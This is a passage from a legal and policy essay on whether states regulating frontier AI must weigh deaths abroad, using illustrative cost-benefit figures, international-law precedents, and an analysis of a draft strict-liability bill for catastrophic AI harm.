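**Safeguards that work only for some people.** The cancer-detection software that Oweke describes had no darker skin tones in its training data, so a regulator in a mostly white country might test it on local patients and find nothing wrong. A frontier model could have a similar defect if its developer tested whether it refuses dangerous requests in English but never ran the same tests in Hausa. Both American laws make developers list the languages a model supports, but neither expressly requires them to test its safeguards in each one.

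A regulator concerned only with residents would have no reason to act on hazards they do not face, such as a threat to the old control systems that only power stations abroad still use.

In these cases, a definition that covers only residents would leave people abroad unprotected. If no other law protected them, the host state would probably fail to show due diligence. This assumes that the no-harm rule covers software. International law would require the state to give some official the power to act on foreign risks, though it probably does not prescribe the wording of the statute.

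### A safeguard that fails a domestic count

An official with the power to consider foreigners must still decide how much weight to give them. Suppose a type of AI model creates a 1 per cent risk each year of a pandemic that would kill a million people, spread across countries in proportion to population. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year. If the host state has 4 per cent of the world's population, 400 of those deaths are at home and 9,600 abroad.

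Regulators often put a money value on reducing the risk of death, to compare it with the cost of a rule. At $10 million a life, preventing the domestic deaths is worth $4 billion a year and preventing all of them is worth $100 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk completely for $20 billion a year would therefore fail a cost-benefit test if the regulator counted only residents, but pass easily if it counted everyone.

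A government could also give foreign deaths partial weight. If a foreign death counts for a fraction *w* of a domestic one, the safeguard's yearly benefit in billions of dollars is 4 + 96*w*, and the safeguard breaks even when *w* is one-sixth.

| Weight of a foreign death | Yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 billion | −$16 billion |
| One-tenth | $13.6 billion | −$6.4 billion |
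| One-sixth | $20 billion | 0 |
| Equal | $100 billion | +$80 billion |

To adopt the safeguard, the regulator would therefore only have to value a foreigner's life at least a sixth as much as a resident's. Valuing lives by local income could implicitly put foreigners below that threshold, because average incomes in many poor countries are less than a tenth of those in rich ones.

A larger population would not necessarily change the result. China has about 17 per cent of the world's people, so a regulator there that counted only domestic benefits would value the safeguard at $17 billion and still reject it. Each of the two main host states could therefore reject a measure whose worldwide benefits are five times its cost.

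Whether to count harms abroad matters less for the very worst outcomes. A yearly risk of human extinction of one in 10,000 would mean about 33,000 expected deaths in a country with 4 per cent of the world's people. At the same value per life, removing that risk would be worth about $330 billion a year to residents alone. The choice also matters less for cheap safeguards, because any safeguard costing under $4 billion in the first example passes even if only domestic harms count. The choice determines the result for expensive safeguards against disasters that would kill many people but leave most of the world alive.

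These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. If the yearly risk were 5 per cent, the safeguard would break even on domestic deaths alone. At 0.1 per cent, it would fall short even if deaths worldwide were counted.

### What equitable balancing requires

The 2001 articles don't require states to do this calculation. Article 10 only lists factors for an equitable balance of interests. Pemmaraju recalls that Robert Quentin-Baxter, the project's first rapporteur, saw no simple formula for reconciling one state's freedom to act with another's freedom from harm. But Quentin-Baxter thought state practice consistently showed that a state where a danger arises owes other states "a duty to contain that danger".

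Giving foreign deaths no value is hard to reconcile with this. A host state that does so has weighed only its own interests, but it must take other states' interests into account even if consultations fail.

The law is much less clear on whether harms abroad must count equally. The best authority for equality is the Swiss shooting-range case cited by the *Trail Smelter* tribunal, in which a neighbouring canton's inhabitants were entitled to as much protection as a canton's own. A host state that would spend $20 billion a year to prevent 10,000 expected deaths at home, but not to prevent 10,000 abroad, gives foreigners less protection than it gives its residents. But the cantons belonged to one federation, and a national court decided the case. Governments have never accepted in general that they must value foreigners' lives as highly as their own citizens', and most of their spending is based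 on the opposite assumption.

The safeguard differs from foreign aid because it addresses a danger that comes from the host state's own territory. This is true even though the host state's companies and customers would pay for it and 96 per cent of the benefit would go abroad. Similarly, a factory owner who stops poisoning a river is ending a harm the factory caused, not giving aid to the villagers downstream.

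The objection has some force over who should pay, because Article 10 lists the willingness of the states at risk to contribute as a factor. In the example, the safeguard leaves the host state $16 billion a year worse off, counting only its own costs and benefits. The rest of the world could pay that amount and still be $80 billion better off. Such an offer would make it very hard for the host state to call the safeguard unreasonable. Without one, the host state could ask for a contribution but could not ignore the risk until somebody paid, because the International Law Commission expected the operator to bear the cost of prevention.

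Counting effects on foreigners will not always favour stricter rules. According to Pemmaraju, a principal aim of the Commission's 1996 draft was to facilitate activities that were mostly beneficial to society despite their adverse effects. If the safeguard delayed medicines that would have saved 9,000 lives a year, its cost would rise by $90 billion and it would fail a global cost-benefit test. A regulator can't fairly count the foreigners a model might kill without also counting those it might cure.

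Equitable balancing probably requires the host state to estimate foreign deaths, give them real weight and explain its decision. It does not require the state to adopt every safeguard that passes a global test. In this example, though, the benefit is so much larger than the cost that the state would need a strong reason to refuse, such as evidence that $20 billion a year would close the industry down. Even that might not be enough when refusing would leave a 1 per cent chance each year of a million deaths.

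### Precedents for counting effects abroad

Governments have assessed effects in other countries for decades, mostly environmental ones. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, requires its parties to assess the cross-border effects of certain projects, including nuclear power stations, large dams and oil refineries. The host state must notify its neighbours no later than it informs its own public. It must give people in the affected areas abroad an opportunity to comment equivalent to its own public's, and take due account of the comments and the assessment in its final decision.

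Britain, France and Canada are parties to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and China has not joined. The treaty covers effects on human health and safety as well as on nature, so its subject matter is wider than pollution. But its list of projects does not include software, and it does not cover exclusively global effects. Governments must also take foreign effects into account, but the treaty does not specify how much weight to give them.

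In January 1979, President Carter took a unilateral step in the same direction by issuing Executive Order 12114. The order required federal agencies to review the significant environmental effects of major federal actions on places such as the high seas and on foreign countries that had no part in the action. It also covered actions that supplied another country with a product that American law banned or strictly regulated because its toxic effects created a serious public health risk. An AI model withdrawn at home but sold abroad would raise the same problem.

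The order would do little about frontier AI as it stands. A private company's training run is not a federal action, although a federal licence for the run might be. The order covers only the natural and physical environment, exempts intelligence work and arms transfers, among other things, and gives nobody a right to sue. It is still useful as evidence that American agencies can consider harm abroad without giving up control over the decision.

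American regulators have argued much more about whether to count foreign benefits in dollar terms. In Circular A-4 (2003), the White House budget office told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and to report any effects abroad separately. The Obama administration nevertheless counted worldwide damage when it estimated the social cost of carbon, the harm from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. Its central estimate was roughly $50. The first Trump administration counted only domestic damage and discounted future harm differently, which together brought the figure below $10.

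American courts have allowed agencies to count harms abroad, and one court has rejected an agency's decision not to. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators even though the Energy Department had counted climate benefits worldwide. In 2020 a federal judge in California overturned the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, partly because the Interior Department had counted only domestic harm. Both courts applied American administrative law and did not decide what the United States owes to other states.

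In 2023 the Biden administration revised the circular to let agencies include effects on foreigners in their main analysis in several situations, including where international legal obligations required or supported it. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version.

Under the 2003 rules, an agency considering the $20 billion safeguard would count only $4 billion of benefits in its main analysis, which would therefore show a net loss of $16 billion. The agency could report the other $96 billion separately, and an official could still rely on the foreign deaths if the relevant statute allowed it.

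Another government could cite the separate reporting to show that American agencies are able to count foreign deaths. American practice would be harder to cite as proof of customary international law, because the rules have changed with the party in power and the agencies that counted globally mostly gave policy reasons, such as encouraging other countries to do the same, rather than citing a legal duty.

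### Could foreign victims sue on equal terms?

Article 15 of the 2001 articles forbids discrimination by nationality, residence or place of injury, but a state can comply by giving nobody a claim. New York's law comes close to this. It creates no private right to sue, and the attorney general recovers its penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Foreign families would be in the same position as families in Brooklyn and would have to rely on other law, such as negligence, which the New York State Senate bill leaves in place.

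The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, has proposed giving victims much more. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design and safety choices. Proving it would be even harder for a family on another continent.

The bill itself, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, is a draft that any US state could adopt. It would make frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of fault, much as the Commission's 2006 principles recommend. Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

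- at least 100 deaths
- at least 500 people with substantial injuries or illness
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months, and property damage can also add up over twelve months. The high threshold is hard on victims, but it doesn't discriminate by location. The sixty deaths in the two hospitals would be too few on their own to meet it, and so would sixty deaths in the state that passed the law.

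The bill's treatment of nationality complies with Article 15. It counts the deaths of "persons" and lets "any person" who suffers catastrophic harm sue, alone or as part of a class action. It also overrides contract terms that would send a claim to arbitration or choose a particular court or legal system in advance. This would help a foreign hospital that had accepted a developer's standard terms.

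Residence is slightly more difficult. The bill applies if a resident of the state suffers the harm, if the harm occurs at least partly in the state, or if the model was available in the state or someone accessed it from there. Foreign victims would normally have to rely on the last condition. They could easily meet it for a public model, because customers in every American state can usually reach one over the internet. For an unreleased agent, like the one in the hospital example, the families would have to show that someone had deployed or accessed it in the state. They probably could if the developer's engineers worked there, but probably could not if only Vermont had passed the law and the developer was in California. A victim who lived in Vermont could sue wherever the agent was used.

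The bill treats injuries differently depending on where they occur, which Article 15 forbids. Its definition of critical infrastructure relies on a federal statute about systems vital to the United States, or on assets whose loss would debilitate the state that passes the law. Suppose an agent shuts down a power grid in that state for a week and thirty people die. The disruption counts as catastrophic harm, so their families can sue without proving fault. If the same agent shuts down a grid in the Philippines and thirty people die, their families have no claim under the bill unless other victims or property damage bring the total above one of the other thresholds.

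The bill also leaves judges free to dismiss foreign claims because another country's courts are more suitable, as an American court did with the Bhopal claims. Overriding a contract's choice of court does not remove that power. American judges also give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to a resident's. A judge who kept the case might still apply the law of the country where the patients died, which could require proof of negligence. Dismissals for convenience usually have reasons besides the place of the harm, such as where the witnesses live, so they might not breach Article 15 even though they would hurt foreign families most.

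Another gap affects all victims equally. The Future of Life Institute bill does not require developers to carry insurance, although its findings state that the harm could be too large for any victim or smaller company to absorb. A family in Manila could win its case and find that the developer's money had already gone to other claimants.

If a US state passed the bill unchanged, the United States would probably not breach customary international law, because there is little evidence that Article 15 is part of it. Foreign victims would also be better off than they are now. The drafters could remove most of the unequal treatment by extending the definition of infrastructure to comparable systems in other countries, and by telling courts to hear claims against in-state developers regardless of where the victims were injured.
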